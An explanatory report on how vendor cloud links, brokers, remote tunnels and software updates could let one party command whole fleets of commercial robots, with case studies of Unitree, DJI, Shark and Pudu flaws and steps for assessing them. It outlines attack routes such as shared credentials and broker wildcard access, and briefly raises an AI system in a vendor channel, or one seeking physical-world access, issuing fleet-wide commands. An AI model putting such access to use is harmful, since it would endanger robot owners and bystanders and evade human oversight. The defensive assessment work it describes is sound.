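# Cloud links, remote access and software updates as channels for commanding whole fleets of commercial robots

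## How a commercial robot is connected to its maker

Most commercial robots, from vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers to four-legged inspection machines and humanoids, keep an internet connection to the company that made them. That company, the vendor, runs the servers that receive the robots' fault reports and supply their software updates. Owners can often use the same servers to operate a robot by phone from another city. A vendor channel is any connection through which the vendor can read from, steer, stop or reprogram robots it has sold. A fleet is all the robots of one make or model that depend on the same vendor services, whoever owns them.

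Phones and office computers have had similar links to their makers for decades, but robots differ because they move. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) gives the kinetic energy of a 50 kg four-legged robot running at 3 metres per second as about 225 joules, enough to injure someone severely. A weakness in the vendor's systems may also affect many robots. In an abstract for a talk at the December 2025 congress of CCC, the German hackers' association, the researchers Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao wrote that a flaw in the cloud services of the Chinese maker Unitree let them take over any internet-connected G1, the company's humanoid robot.

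An attacker who can take over any robot they choose may still have to take them over one at a time. A fleet-wide command, by contrast, is an order that one party can make most of a fleet carry out within a short time. Buyers, insurers and regulators need to know whether someone could send one through a single vendor channel.

### From the phone to the motors

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed how the Go2, Unitree's robot dog, is set up before its owner gives it any commands, by recording its Bluetooth traffic and taking the phone app apart. A new Go2 is not yet on the owner's Wi-Fi, so the app first connects to it over Bluetooth, reads its serial number, and sends it the network's name and password. The app then sends the serial number to Unitree's server along with a token from the owner's account. If the server has no owner on file for that robot, it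 records the sender as the owner, a step known as binding. The server uses that record for every later ownership check, which tests whether an account is entitled to the particular robot it requests.

Once online, the robot opens a connection to a message broker, a server that passes messages between robots, phone apps and the vendor. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, but it lets devices inside connect out and receive replies over the same connection. By keeping its connection to the broker open, the robot stays reachable without any change to the router.

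Many brokers, including Unitree's, use a protocol called MQTT, which labels every message with a topic that looks like a file path. If robot 1234 subscribes to the topic "robots/1234/commands" (an invented example), the broker sends it a copy of every message published to that topic. If a thousand robots subscribe to the same topic, one message reaches them all. Only the broker's list of permissions stops a stranger from publishing to robot 1234's topic, and MQTT doesn't require vendors to keep those permissions narrow.

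To apply permissions, the broker must identify each caller by a credential, which can be a password, key, token or certificate. A device certificate is a small file in which an authority, usually the vendor, certifies by cryptographic signature that a certain public key belongs to a certain robot. The robot keeps the matching private key and proves it has this key each time it connects. If two robots have the same private key, the broker can't use this proof to tell them apart.

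When the owner is away from home and steers the robot with the app's on-screen joystick, the robot sends live video and laser-scanner data to the phone and receives motion commands over a separate link. This link is built with WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers. According to Unitree's description of the G1's architecture, the broker carries only the messages that set up the link. A STUN server then tells the app and the robot their own public internet addresses, so that they can swap addresses and connect directly. If their routers prevent that, a TURN server in Unitree's cloud relays the traffic, which the company says it neither collects nor analyses. Huang and colleagues found that each command on the Go2 is a short structured text that names a function and its settings, with no proof of who sent it. The robot obeys the command because it arrives over a session that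 the robot has already accepted.

Inside the robot, one program receives the command over the WebRTC link and passes it to an internal messaging system. According to Unitree's developer documentation, this system uses publishing and subscribing for continuous data, and requests and replies for switching functions. The motion program receives the order to walk forward and works out what each joint must do, and a lower-level program drives the motors.

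Those last steps cannot easily move to the cloud. A four-legged robot corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to Sabouri, and a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on a staircase. A person steering with a handheld controller can tolerate a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds. So the remote party normally tells the robot where to go, and software on board computes the movements needed to get there. Changing how the robot moves therefore requires changing that software.

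### Inside the Unitree G1

The G1 is a good worked example because an outsider has dismantled one, copied its file system and watched its programs run. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes this work in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a report from the security firm Alias Robotics. Unitree has since released an upgraded model, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026), so the details below apply to the 2025 machine.

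The system consists of the cloud services, the phone app and the robot. The cloud services are the broker, the STUN and TURN servers, and a web service that binds robots to accounts. The developer edition of the robot, the G1 EDU, has two computers. Owners can program new behaviour on PC2, but only Unitree can inspect or replace its motion control software on PC1, which keeps the robot upright.

Attackers can still get into robots that are closed to their owners. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that the researcher Olivier Laflamme had found two ways to gain root access, or full administrative control of a robot's computer, on the G1 EDU. One starts within Bluetooth range and ends on the computer that controls walking. Huang and colleagues describe how root access on the Go2 lets an intruder alter the control programs, disable safety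 subsystems, install lasting back doors or replace the firmware.

Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 services on the G1. A program called the master service starts them, watches them and restarts those that fail. Mayoral-Vilches reconstructed the start-up list, which has thirteen groups. Network set-up and two update scripts come first, the program that handles the motors is sixth, walking and balance are eighth, and the WebRTC link is twelfth. The list may not be exact, because Mayoral-Vilches fully broke only one of the two encryption layers around the configuration files. But the broad order, with updates before motion, agrees with the logs and process records from the running robot.

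A vendor has good reason to start the updater before the walking software. If a bad release breaks the walking software, the updater is already running and can fetch a repair. But this order could also let whoever controls the updater replace the walking software before the robot takes a step.

The updater and a program that reports the robot's condition each keep a connection open to the broker. Mayoral-Vilches saw these connections open within five seconds of boot, and found neither a consent screen nor an opt-out. Unitree states in its documentation that the G1 joins the cloud only after the user authorises it. The two accounts could both be true if Unitree counts binding the robot to an account as authorisation. Recording the traffic of a robot not bound to any account would help settle the question.

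Some robots also have a remote tunnel, a connection the robot opens outward that lets someone outside get past the owner's firewall. Sabouri cites the 2025 discovery that Unitree robots kept a standing connection to company servers through a tunnelling service called CloudSail. A tunnel can carry a whole login session, whereas a broker only delivers messages that the robot's programs are already written to handle. Someone who logs in with root access can do almost anything on the robot.

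### Four powers: see, stop, steer, rewrite

A vendor channel can give four quite different powers, and a vendor has ordinary business reasons for wanting each of them.

| Power | What its holder can do | Why a vendor wants it | Where it sits on the G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Read telemetry (the data a robot sends about its own state and surroundings), or watch through the cameras | Fault diagnosis, usage statistics, training data | Condition reports through the broker; video over WebRTC |
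| Stop | Halt a movement, end a program or disable the robot | Containing a dangerous defect; disabling stolen units | Motion commands; the master service, for someone with root access |
| Steer | Move the robot live or send it on a task | Freeing a stuck robot; giving owners remote control | Motion commands over WebRTC |
| Rewrite | Replace the robot's software | Security fixes, repairs, new skills | The updater, through the broker |

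Teleoperation, the live remote control of a robot by a person, gets a stuck robot moving and also produces a recording of a person doing the task through the robot's body. Developers can train a control model on these recordings, so a vendor may want to keep the remote connection even after its robots rarely need help getting unstuck.

Stopping a wheeled robot is mostly harmless because it just stays where it is, but a legged robot that loses its balance control falls over. Stopping a whole fleet would also cause an outage at every warehouse or hospital that relies on it.

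The power to rewrite a robot's software includes the other three powers, because new software can switch on a camera stream, disable a stop function or accept steering from a different party. Someone steering a robot loses control when the link drops, but altered software keeps running after the robot is disconnected. An over-the-air update, which delivers new software through the internet, is slower than a joystick but can change much more of how the robot works. Code signing, a cryptographic mark that lets the robot verify who issued an update and that nobody has altered it, limits who can use this power without limiting what an update can do.

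Robots still need updates. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released firmware on September 1, 2026 that reportedly blocks Laflamme's attack. Owners could hardly have written that fix themselves, since they have no access to the computer it repairs. The same article describes a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific weaknesses have a confirmed fix. Cutting the update channel would leave robots with even fewer repairs.

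An owner cannot always accept one function of the connection and refuse another. According to Unitree, a single module on the G1 uploads fault data, handles upgrades and forwards the messages that set up remote control, all through the broker. An owner who blocked the broker at the firewall to stop the robot from sending out telemetry would also lose security fixes.

### What a fleet-wide command requires

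One party can command a fleet only if the channel reaches all or nearly all of the robots, every robot accepts the same authority, and nothing on the robots blocks the order.

Some robots cannot be reached remotely because their batteries are flat or their owners never connected them to a network. An open-source control library for the Go2 and G1, published on PyPI, the public index of Python software, can connect directly to the robot or over a shared local network; only its remote mode goes through Unitree's relay and needs a Unitree account. Mayoral-Vilches found one broker address for China and another as the default elsewhere, so an intruder on one broker would not necessarily reach the robots on the other. For some purposes, however, shared firmware can make the fleet larger than a single model. An entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE 2025 35027* (2025), records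 the same flaw in the Go2, G1, H1 and B2, which share firmware.

When robots share a credential, someone who copies it from one may be able to use it on the others. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which has a separate cryptographic key for each unit, with Unitree robots, whose disclosed weaknesses have included fleet-wide credentials. Mayoral-Vilches lists the credentials for the G1's broker as identical on all devices, but an AI agent running on one robot inferred this and did not test it on a second. Separate keys are not enough if a server doesn't properly control who can get them. Until July 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., a Unitree cloud service would give a G1's secret key to any logged-in account without checking who owned the robot.

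Even with separate keys and a working ownership check, the whole fleet still accepts the vendor's authority. Per-device keys protect owners from one another, but they do little against someone who controls the server that connects to every robot or holds the key used to sign everyone's updates.

A local limit is a stop or restriction on the robot itself that a remote order cannot switch off, such as a physical switch that cuts power to the motors. A speed cap in software is not a local limit if an update can remove it. An owner's right to decline an update helps only if the robot waits for the owner's decision before installing it.

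To judge a particular make, an assessor first lists every connection the robot opens, including those missing from the manual, and then tests, on robots bought for the purpose, whether one robot's credential gives access to another. The assessor examines remote maintenance, live control and updates separately because they carry different powers, and then checks which orders the robot or its owner can refuse. These findings are needed before estimating what share of the fleet one party could command at once and considering who that party might be. It could be an employee or an intruder with the employee's password. In an AI-run vendor channel, where AI systems handle the updates, the operations or the robot-controlling models with little human review, it could be one of those systems. The rules worth writing into laws and purchase contracts depend on the results of these checks.

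## Finding every connection the robot opens

An owner can't judge a vendor channel without knowing it exists, so the assessment begins with an inventory. For each connection, the assessor needs to know which program opens it, where it leads, what data goes out and what commands could come back. The assessor reads the vendor's documents, lists the programs that start at boot, records the robot's traffic from power-on and compares the results. Any of these steps can miss a connection, and the assessor has to repeat them after every software update.

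### Documents and start-up programs

The useful documents include the manual, the developer documentation, the privacy policy and the terms of any online service the vendor offers for the robot. Unitree states in the privacy policy for its phone app that it collects information about how owners operate its robot dogs, including the walking mode. So the company collects data about steering as well as faults. But a policy for the app may leave out programs that run on the robot itself.

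Sabouri lists what to establish before describing a robot's cloud connection as surveillance: what telemetry the robot sends, to which addresses, with what authentication, and whether the owner can opt out. If the documents omit any of this, the assessor has to measure it.

The assessor next logs in to each computer on the robot and lists the programs that start at boot. Many robots run Linux, which has standard tools for this. For each program, the assessor notes what it is for, who made it and whether it has a network connection open. A boot list leaves out programs that wait for a trigger, such as a scheduled time or a message from the vendor. Searching the robot's storage may reveal these, although finding a program there doesn't prove that anyone uses it.

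Some vendors make this step very hard. The G1, for example, has a locked motion computer and encrypted start-up files. Unless the vendor supplies a list of connections, the assessor depends on researchers who have broken into the robot, and their findings may not hold for later software.

### The tunnel inside the Unitree Go1

A list of the programs that start at boot would have exposed the hidden remote tunnel on the Go1, a robot dog that Unitree released in 2021 and has since discontinued. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that a Raspberry Pi, a small Linux computer inside the robot, started a tunnelling program whenever it booted. The program was part of CloudSail, a commercial remote-access service from the Chinese company Zhexi Technology. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), the Go1's documentation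 did not mention the tunnel, and owners had no chance to opt in or out.

Businesses normally use CloudSail to reach industrial equipment behind a firewall. The program on the Go1 contacted the service as soon as the robot had internet access. Someone with the right management key could then use the service to link their own computer to the robot.

Makris and Finisterre recovered a working key. The security news site CyberInsider reported that they could use it to list every connected robot with its internet address and open a tunnel to any that were online. Through the tunnel they could reach the robot's web interface, which required no password, and watch through its cameras. Logging in to the robot's Raspberry Pi did require a password, but Unitree shipped the Go1 with a standard one. If the owner had never changed it, anyone with the key could log in, steer or stop the robot, change its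 programs, and use it to reach other devices on the owner's network.

CloudSail's records listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some point, according to the two researchers' report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Only two were still active when the researchers looked, so an intruder could have commanded far fewer than 1,919 robots at any one moment. All three versions of the Go1 had the same tunnel software, and one key gave access to any of them that came online. Most of the connections came from Chinese internet addresses, according to CyberInsider, but others came from companies and universities outside China, including MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Waterloo. A few robots had connected through Starlink, the satellite internet service.

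heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* gives the flaw a severity of 6.6 out of 10, which counts as medium. The score is this low partly because it assumes that an attacker must first obtain a privileged credential. It also rates the effect on a single system. A key that opens two thousand robots scores no higher than a key that opens one, so a buyer who sorts flaws by severity could easily overlook a fleet-wide one.

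Unitree says it launched the tunnel service on October 19, 2021. The first public warning was a Twitter message on December 2, 2023, telling the company about a suspected backdoor. Makris and Finisterre published their findings on March 21, 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day. AHA! says the key was withdrawn on March 23 and Unitree says March 24, but the time difference between Texas and China could explain the discrepancy. AHA! issued its advisory on March 27, and Unitree says it shut down the whole tunnel service on March 29. The key was withdrawn almost sixteen months after the first warning and within three days of the researchers publishing proof.

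### Backdoor or unfinished product

In a statement reproduced in full in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called the problem a security vulnerability and denied that it was a backdoor. The company said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key. It argued that the loss had nothing to do with its own security management, because the tunnel provider had issued, stored and checked the key. Unitree also said that the tunnel was meant to let customers operate the Go1 remotely, that very few Go1s were online, and that the Go2, B2, H1 and G1 had never used the service.

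Unitree argued that a backdoor requires concealment and intent. It pointed out that the tunnel's files were visible to anyone who logged in to the robot with the default password. But owners would have to know what to look for, and seeing a file in a program directory wouldn't show them that outsiders could connect. Unitree also cited a service agreement on its tunnel website that mentions security risks. That would be a good answer if owners had to accept the agreement before their robots joined the service, but according to the researchers, Go1s all over the world enrolled automatically.

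The company also said that the Go1 is completely offline by default, which is compatible with what the researchers found. The robot stays offline until its owner connects it to a network, and then the tunnel program opens its own connection without the owner's approval. An owner who gives the robot a Wi-Fi password has agreed to let it go online, but not to let strangers log in.

The evidence on intent is weaker. The researchers found remains of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page, which would fit a paid remote-control service that Unitree started building but never launched. Makris said in Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* that the researchers couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to create a surveillance tool or whether this was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called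 the flaw intentional, but the published findings don't establish that.

Unitree says the tunnel was for customers, so "leftover maintenance service" isn't quite the right description either. It was still running more than three years after launch. It seems most likely to have been an unfinished product that nobody switched off, though the evidence can't exclude spying. Owners were exposed in either case. Recorded Future (2026), a security intelligence company, likewise notes that robots may be reachable in ways their operators don't expect, whichever description is right. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 408*, an AI newsletter, observed that an AI system trying to act in the physical world would need just this kind of access, and wondered how many similar openings exist in other robots and drones.

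The tunnel program on the robot still started at boot after the key was withdrawn, and it would have worked with a new one. AHA! warns that the exposure will return if the manufacturer issues a new key, and advises owners to disable the program on the robot itself. Changing the default password is a poor substitute, because some of the robot's own scripts rely on it.

Unitree says it shut down the service five days later, which is a stronger measure than changing the key. But an owner can't verify the shutdown, and the company could reverse it. The tunnel provider has also changed hands since the launch, so control of a channel can pass to a company the robot's buyer never dealt with. An inventory should therefore list the tunnel as present for as long as its program remains on the robot.

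### Recording the traffic

The assessor records traffic by putting a router or computer they control between the robot and the internet. Recording should begin before the robot is switched on, because a robot like the G1 connects almost as soon as it boots. It should also run for several days and cover idling, walking, charging and use of the app, since some programs connect rarely or only during certain activities.

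The assessor should record traffic on the local network as well as traffic to the internet. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that the G1 also sends internal messages carrying sound, video and laser-scanner data over the local network without encryption, so anyone on the same network segment could read them. Some robots may also have a mobile-phone modem, whose traffic bypasses the owner's router, so the assessor should look for a SIM card.

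Most robots encrypt what they send, so the recording shows addresses, times and amounts of data but not contents. Those details can still be revealing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of robots that run on large AI models, cites work in which outsiders inferred household routines from the encrypted traffic of robot vacuums. *Robots are prone to privacy leaks despite encryption*, from the University of Waterloo, describes an experiment in which a robot arm picked up an object, poured water, turned on a switch and pressed a key. Researchers identified the action 97 per cent of the time from encrypted traffic alone.

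An assessor can use this weakness to look for audio uploads. If a robot uploads much more data when people talk near it than when the room is silent, it may be sending sound. The comparison won't catch a robot that stores audio and uploads it later, unless the assessor records network traffic for long enough to include the upload.

An idle tunnel is harder to recognise. It may look like a small, regular exchange with an unfamiliar server, and nothing in that exchange shows that someone could log in through it. If the tunnel program hasn't started, there is no traffic to record. The assessor therefore also needs the boot list and the search of the robot's storage.

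Reading the contents of encrypted connections means capturing the data inside the robot just before encryption, which usually requires root access. Mayoral-Vilches did this on a G1 in September 2025 by intercepting the function that programs call to encrypt their data.

### What the G1 sent in ten minutes

The ten-minute capture on September 9, 2025, covered the persistent connections of the G1's status and update programs. Mayoral-Vilches found that the robot was configured to report every 300 seconds. Each captured message was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained the voltage of every battery cell, the robot's tilt and heading, the position and temperature of its joints, a list of running services and the processor load. A chat program was connected to a third server, and its check of that server's identity was switched off.

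In the abstract of the same report, Mayoral-Vilches makes the much bigger claim that the connections were transmitting data "including audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data". The more careful companion paper, which lists Makris and Finisterre as co-authors, describes sound, video and mapping streams seen inside the robot, but says that "our limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". It also reports finding Amazon software for streaming video to the cloud. These findings don't show that the G1 sent any sound or pictures, but they do show that it had the means to, which is a reason for concern in a laboratory or hospital.

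In the capture, Mayoral-Vilches counted 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other. Over ten minutes, the larger figure averages about 2.5 kilobits per second. Telephone-quality speech usually takes 8 or more, and video takes far more. So the robot can't have been streaming video to these two servers, and continuous sound is unlikely. It could still have sent short clips or written transcripts. The totals also don't cover the chat program's connection.

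The report also gives transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, which don't match these totals. At those rates the robot would have sent about 77 and 29 megabytes in ten minutes, more than 400 times the amounts that Mayoral-Vilches counted. The rates may describe brief bursts rather than an average. The status reports explain only part of the amounts he counted, since two or three of them would come to less than 15 kilobytes. The rest could be other messages or the overhead of keeping the connections open, and a breakdown by message would show which.

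Other writers have repeated the claim about sound and video with varying care. Sabouri lists recurrent audio capture among the data the G1 sends to remote servers. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) more accurately says that the data "could potentially include" audio and images.

Unitree responded on September 29, 2025. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports the company's statement that its robots go online only when the user authorises it, a claim also made in its documentation. According to Unitree, connected robots send basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's own region, and the company does not collect private or sensitive data without consent. The captured messages largely fit the description "health status", although many owners would not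 expect that to include the position of every joint.

The two sides also disagree about where the data goes. Mayoral-Vilches places the servers in China. An assessor can test this by timing the servers' replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so a server that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A nearby server could still pass the data to another country, and the company that runs it can send commands from anywhere.

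### A later test of a Unitree robot dog

In May 2026 the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan published another test of a Unitree robot, this time a robot dog. According to Failure First (2026), a research blog on failures in AI and robotics, Jordan sent the robot's traffic through a Raspberry Pi set up as a Wi-Fi router. The robot first tried to reach a server in San Jose, California. When it couldn't, it tried other addresses, including a machine at Alibaba Cloud and Baidu and Tencent servers that translate website names into internet addresses.

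According to Gizmodo's *Man Finds Robot Dog Is Bad at Protecting His Chickens*, Jordan concluded that at least some Unitree robots send encrypted data to China and go to great lengths to hide it. Failure First goes further and treats the change of address as proof that the robot can detect monitoring. The accounts differ on what triggered the change. Posch (2026) reports in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* that the suspicious traffic appeared whenever the robot's software detected nobody watching, whereas Failure First reports that it appeared after the robot had failed to reach the American server through a monitoring router.

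These connections may also have a more ordinary explanation. Many connected devices have a list of fallback servers, and many contact public name servers to check that the internet is working. Encrypting telemetry isn't evidence of concealment either, since sending it unencrypted would be less secure.

A better test would change one thing at a time. The assessor could record the traffic beyond an ordinary home router, where the robot is unlikely to detect the recording, and compare runs with the American server reachable and unreachable. If the Chinese addresses appear only when the American server is unreachable, the robot is probably using a fallback list. If they appear or disappear depending on whether there are visible signs of monitoring, while the American server stays reachable, Jordan's explanation becomes much stronger.

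Neither result would reveal what the encrypted messages contain. Laflamme's August 2026 work on the G1 doesn't help either, since Modern Robotics & A.I. describes it as a takeover through Bluetooth. It is still unclear what Unitree's robots do with sound and video. The most direct way to find out would be a longer capture inside the robot while people talk and move nearby.

### Comparing the lists and repeating the work

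Linux can show which program owns each open connection. The assessor can use this to match the traffic to the boot list and then look for each program in the vendor's documents, noting any mismatches, which are the most useful result.

| In the documents | Starts at boot | In the traffic | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The G1's update program | Check that it does only what the vendor describes |
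| No | Yes | Yes | The Go1's CloudSail program | Find out who can use it, and disable it |
| No | No, only in storage | No | The Go1's older tunnel program | Find out what could start it, and remove it |
| No | Can't tell | Yes | A connection from a computer that the owner can't log in to | Ask the vendor, then block the address and see what stops working |

Developers often forget to remove old code, so an unexplained connection isn't necessarily malicious. Yarbo, which makes robot lawnmowers, has told customers that it is testing the removal of unnecessary reporting scripts, old cloud services and third-party programs from its machines. Each would have looked suspicious in an inventory of the robot's connections and was worth listing.

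An inventory describes one version of the software, and an update can add a connection or restart a program that the owner had disabled. After each update, the assessor should make a new boot list, compare the stored files with a saved copy of the old list, and record the traffic again from power-on. Repeating the recording occasionally between updates also makes sense, because the vendor can change the requests its servers send to the robot without installing anything on it.

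## Testing whether one credential opens other people's robots

Once the connections are listed, the assessor can test who is allowed to use them. A server that receives a request has to check who is asking (authentication), usually by means of a credential, and whether that caller is entitled to what they want (authorisation), which includes the ownership check. Similarly, a hotel lock has to recognise the card as one of the hotel's, but it should open only for the guest who has that room.

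A server can authenticate callers properly but fail to check whether they own the robots they are trying to reach, which gives anyone with a valid credential access to everyone's robots. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found faults of this kind at DJI, SharkNinja, Pudu and Unitree. In at least three of the four cases, the researcher needed only a credential from a robot they had bought or from a free account.

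### What a broker should allow and refuse

Suppose one person owns robot 1234 and a neighbour owns robot 5678, which is the same model. Each robot has its own certificate, a status topic for its reports and a commands topic for its orders (the names are again invented).

| Request made with robot 1234's certificate | Right answer | What follows if the broker accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish to robots/1234/status | Accept | Normal operation |
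| Subscribe to robots/1234/commands | Accept | Normal operation |
| Subscribe to robots/5678/status | Refuse | The first owner can read the neighbour's telemetry |
| Subscribe to robots/5678/commands | Refuse | The first owner can see what the neighbour tells the robot to do |
| Publish to robots/5678/status | Refuse | The first owner can send false reports in the name of the neighbour's robot |
| Publish to robots/5678/commands | Refuse | The first owner can command the neighbour's robot |

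The vendor can write one set of these rules for all its robots, using a placeholder for the robot's name that the broker fills in each time a robot connects. The broker must take the name from the certificate. If it accepts whatever name the caller gives, someone with robot 1234's certificate can connect as robot 5678.

MQTT makes reading from a fleet easier than commanding it. A subscriber can use a wildcard to receive messages on every topic that matches a pattern, so a single request may be enough to collect reports from all the robots. Publishers can't use wildcards, so unless the robots also listen to a shared topic, an intruder has to know each robot's name and send it a separate message. The intruder can easily take the names from the reports and send the messages with a short program. So an assessor should test reading and commanding separately, and a limit on how many messages one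 caller can send would slow down a fleet-wide command.

### Reading from thousands of vacuums at DJI

*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Digitpatrox's repost of a February 2026 article from The Verge, describes how Sammy Azdoufal set out to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used the AI coding tool Claude Code to work out how DJI's app communicates with its servers, then extracted the token that authorized his access to his own vacuum. When he connected with that token, about 7,000 vacuums responded.

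On February 10, Azdoufal demonstrated this to a journalist from The Verge. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The total was over 10,000 devices when it included DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. A colleague of the journalist supplied the serial number of a Romo in another country. With that number alone, Azdoufal saw that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

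DroneXL (2026), a news site about drones, traced the fault to a broker that did not restrict access by topic, so any client with a valid credential could use a wildcard to read messages from every device. DJI called it "a backend permission validation issue" and stressed that the vacuums had always encrypted their connections to its servers. The connections were encrypted, but this kind of encryption protects a message on its way to the broker, which then decrypts it and forwards it to every subscriber it has accepted, including Azdoufal.

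The figure of 7,000 counts vacuums whose data Azdoufal could read. He said that he had tried remote driving and live video with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, the technology chief of a French consulting firm, said that a read-only version of the tool had let him watch his own Romo's camera before he had paired the vacuum with an account. DJI had blocked driving, video and sound by the time of the demonstration, so the journalist never saw Azdoufal command a stranger's vacuum. Nobody has shown one order reaching thousands of Romos, though such an order would probably have worked before the block, since the server seems to have treated all the vacuums alike.

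DJI says it found the problem itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. It installed a first fix on February 8, but some of its servers didn't receive it. About half an hour before the demonstration, the company told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the previous week. Thousands of vacuums then appeared on Azdoufal's screen. A second update on February 10 covered the remaining servers, and by the next morning his program could no longer reach any robot, including his own.

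Two other flaws took longer to fix. One let owners view their Romo's video without entering its security PIN. The Verge considered the other too serious to describe before DJI had repaired it. In a March follow-up, reposted by techyes, The Verge reported that DJI had fixed the PIN flaw by late February and expected to finish a wider upgrade within a month. The Verge also reported that DJI would pay Azdoufal for one of his discoveries.

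DJI wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement*, a post from the same day, that it had found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. Its February statement was slightly less reassuring, attributing nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". The same-day post also lists security certificates that the Romo holds under European standards and a scheme run by the testing company UL Solutions. The list doesn't show whether anyone tried one Romo's credential on another. Wilmot (2026) reports in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* that DJI has since added a setting that lets its vacuums work offline.

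### Sending commands with a certificate from one Shark vacuum

Shark vacuums had a similar but more serious fault, because the credential let its holder run commands on other people's machines as well as read data from them. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark RV2320EDUS and copied the certificate inside. Only that step required physical access to the vacuum. The rest happened through AWS, the Amazon cloud service that the maker, SharkNinja, uses for its message broker.

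Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the system to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum. SharkNinja's rules were so broad that anyone with the copied certificate could read from and write to the inboxes of other Shark devices in the same AWS region. A region is a group of Amazon data centres that operates separately from the others, so a certificate from one region didn't give access to vacuums in another.

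Many of the vacuums could also run commands sent from the cloud. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) describes these commands as running with root access. According to the researcher, an attacker could watch through the camera, copy the map of the home, and steal the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored without encryption. Root access would probably also have let an attacker rewrite the vacuum's software.

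Over 24 hours in a single region, the researcher saw 1,517,605 different serial numbers. Devices with 673,816 of these numbers (about 44 per cent) sent replies associated with the command feature. The accounts differ on what prompted the replies. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, describes them as responses to a command probe, which would mean the researcher had sent something to strangers' vacuums. But Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says the researcher watched the devices communicate with the cloud and didn't test them individually. The researcher tested control only on two purchased vacuums.

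The figure of 673,816 is an estimate of how many devices would have accepted a command, and a fairly good one if the replies come from the command feature. It is not a count of devices that anyone took over, and because it covers a whole day, the devices may not all have been online at once. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that attackers had used the flaw against customers.

The researcher also cautioned that it was hard to tell how many devices had certificates with these excessive permissions. An attacker needs only one such certificate, so the danger to the fleet depends more on how many vacuums accept commands sent with it. Those can include vacuums whose own certificates have narrow permissions.

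According to CyberInsider, SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March 2026, and the researcher waited longer than the usual 90 days before going public in July. Malwarebytes wrote in mid-July that the company had known for over six months, which doesn't fit the March date. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on July 20, according to Rogerson, and told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem. The researcher had expected that changing the cloud settings would fix it without new software for the vacuums. For the four months before the fix, owners could only be sure of protection if they took their vacuums offline.

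### The same fault in Pudu's web service

An assessor who tests only the broker could miss the fault found at Pudu Robotics. The Chinese company makes the BellaBot, which carries food in restaurants, and robots for cleaning, disinfecting and indoor delivery. Customers manage the robots through a web service. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, by the pseudonymous researcher BobDaHacker (2025), reports that this service checked whether a caller had a valid token but not whether the token gave any right to the robot in question.

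With a valid token, BobDaHacker could list the robots at any shop or restaurant, see their past calls, change their settings and send them on new errands. A single request for past calls could name up to 20,000 locations, and the service put no limit on the number of requests. An attacker could therefore have quickly searched the customer list for robots to misuse.

BobDaHacker estimated that hundreds of thousands of Pudu robots were in use, but published no count of robots reached or moved. BobDaHacker wrote that an attacker could have, for example, diverted medicine deliveries in a hospital or cancelled every task in a restaurant at the busiest hour. These scenarios are plausible because the robots normally accept errands from the web service. The harm would depend on how the robot itself handles an absurd order, which the post doesn't cover.

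BobDaHacker reported the flaw to Pudu on August 12, 2025, and wrote to more than 50 of its employees on August 21. After getting no answer, the researcher contacted large customers, including Skylark Holdings, which runs over 7,000 restaurants in Japan. Pudu replied within 48 hours that it was developing a patch, and the flaw was fixed two days later. BobDaHacker's original post accused the company of ignoring the reports until its revenue was at risk, but the researcher withdrew that charge on September 3 after a video meeting with Pudu. According to the correction, the company hadn't received the first emails and began working on a fix once it saw the report through other channels. Pudu has since set up an email address for security reports.

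Even in the account more favorable to the company, a flaw affecting every customer went unrepaired for about two weeks because an outsider couldn't find anyone at the company to tell. A buyer can check in a few minutes whether a company publishes a security contact, and could send a harmless question to see whether someone answers.

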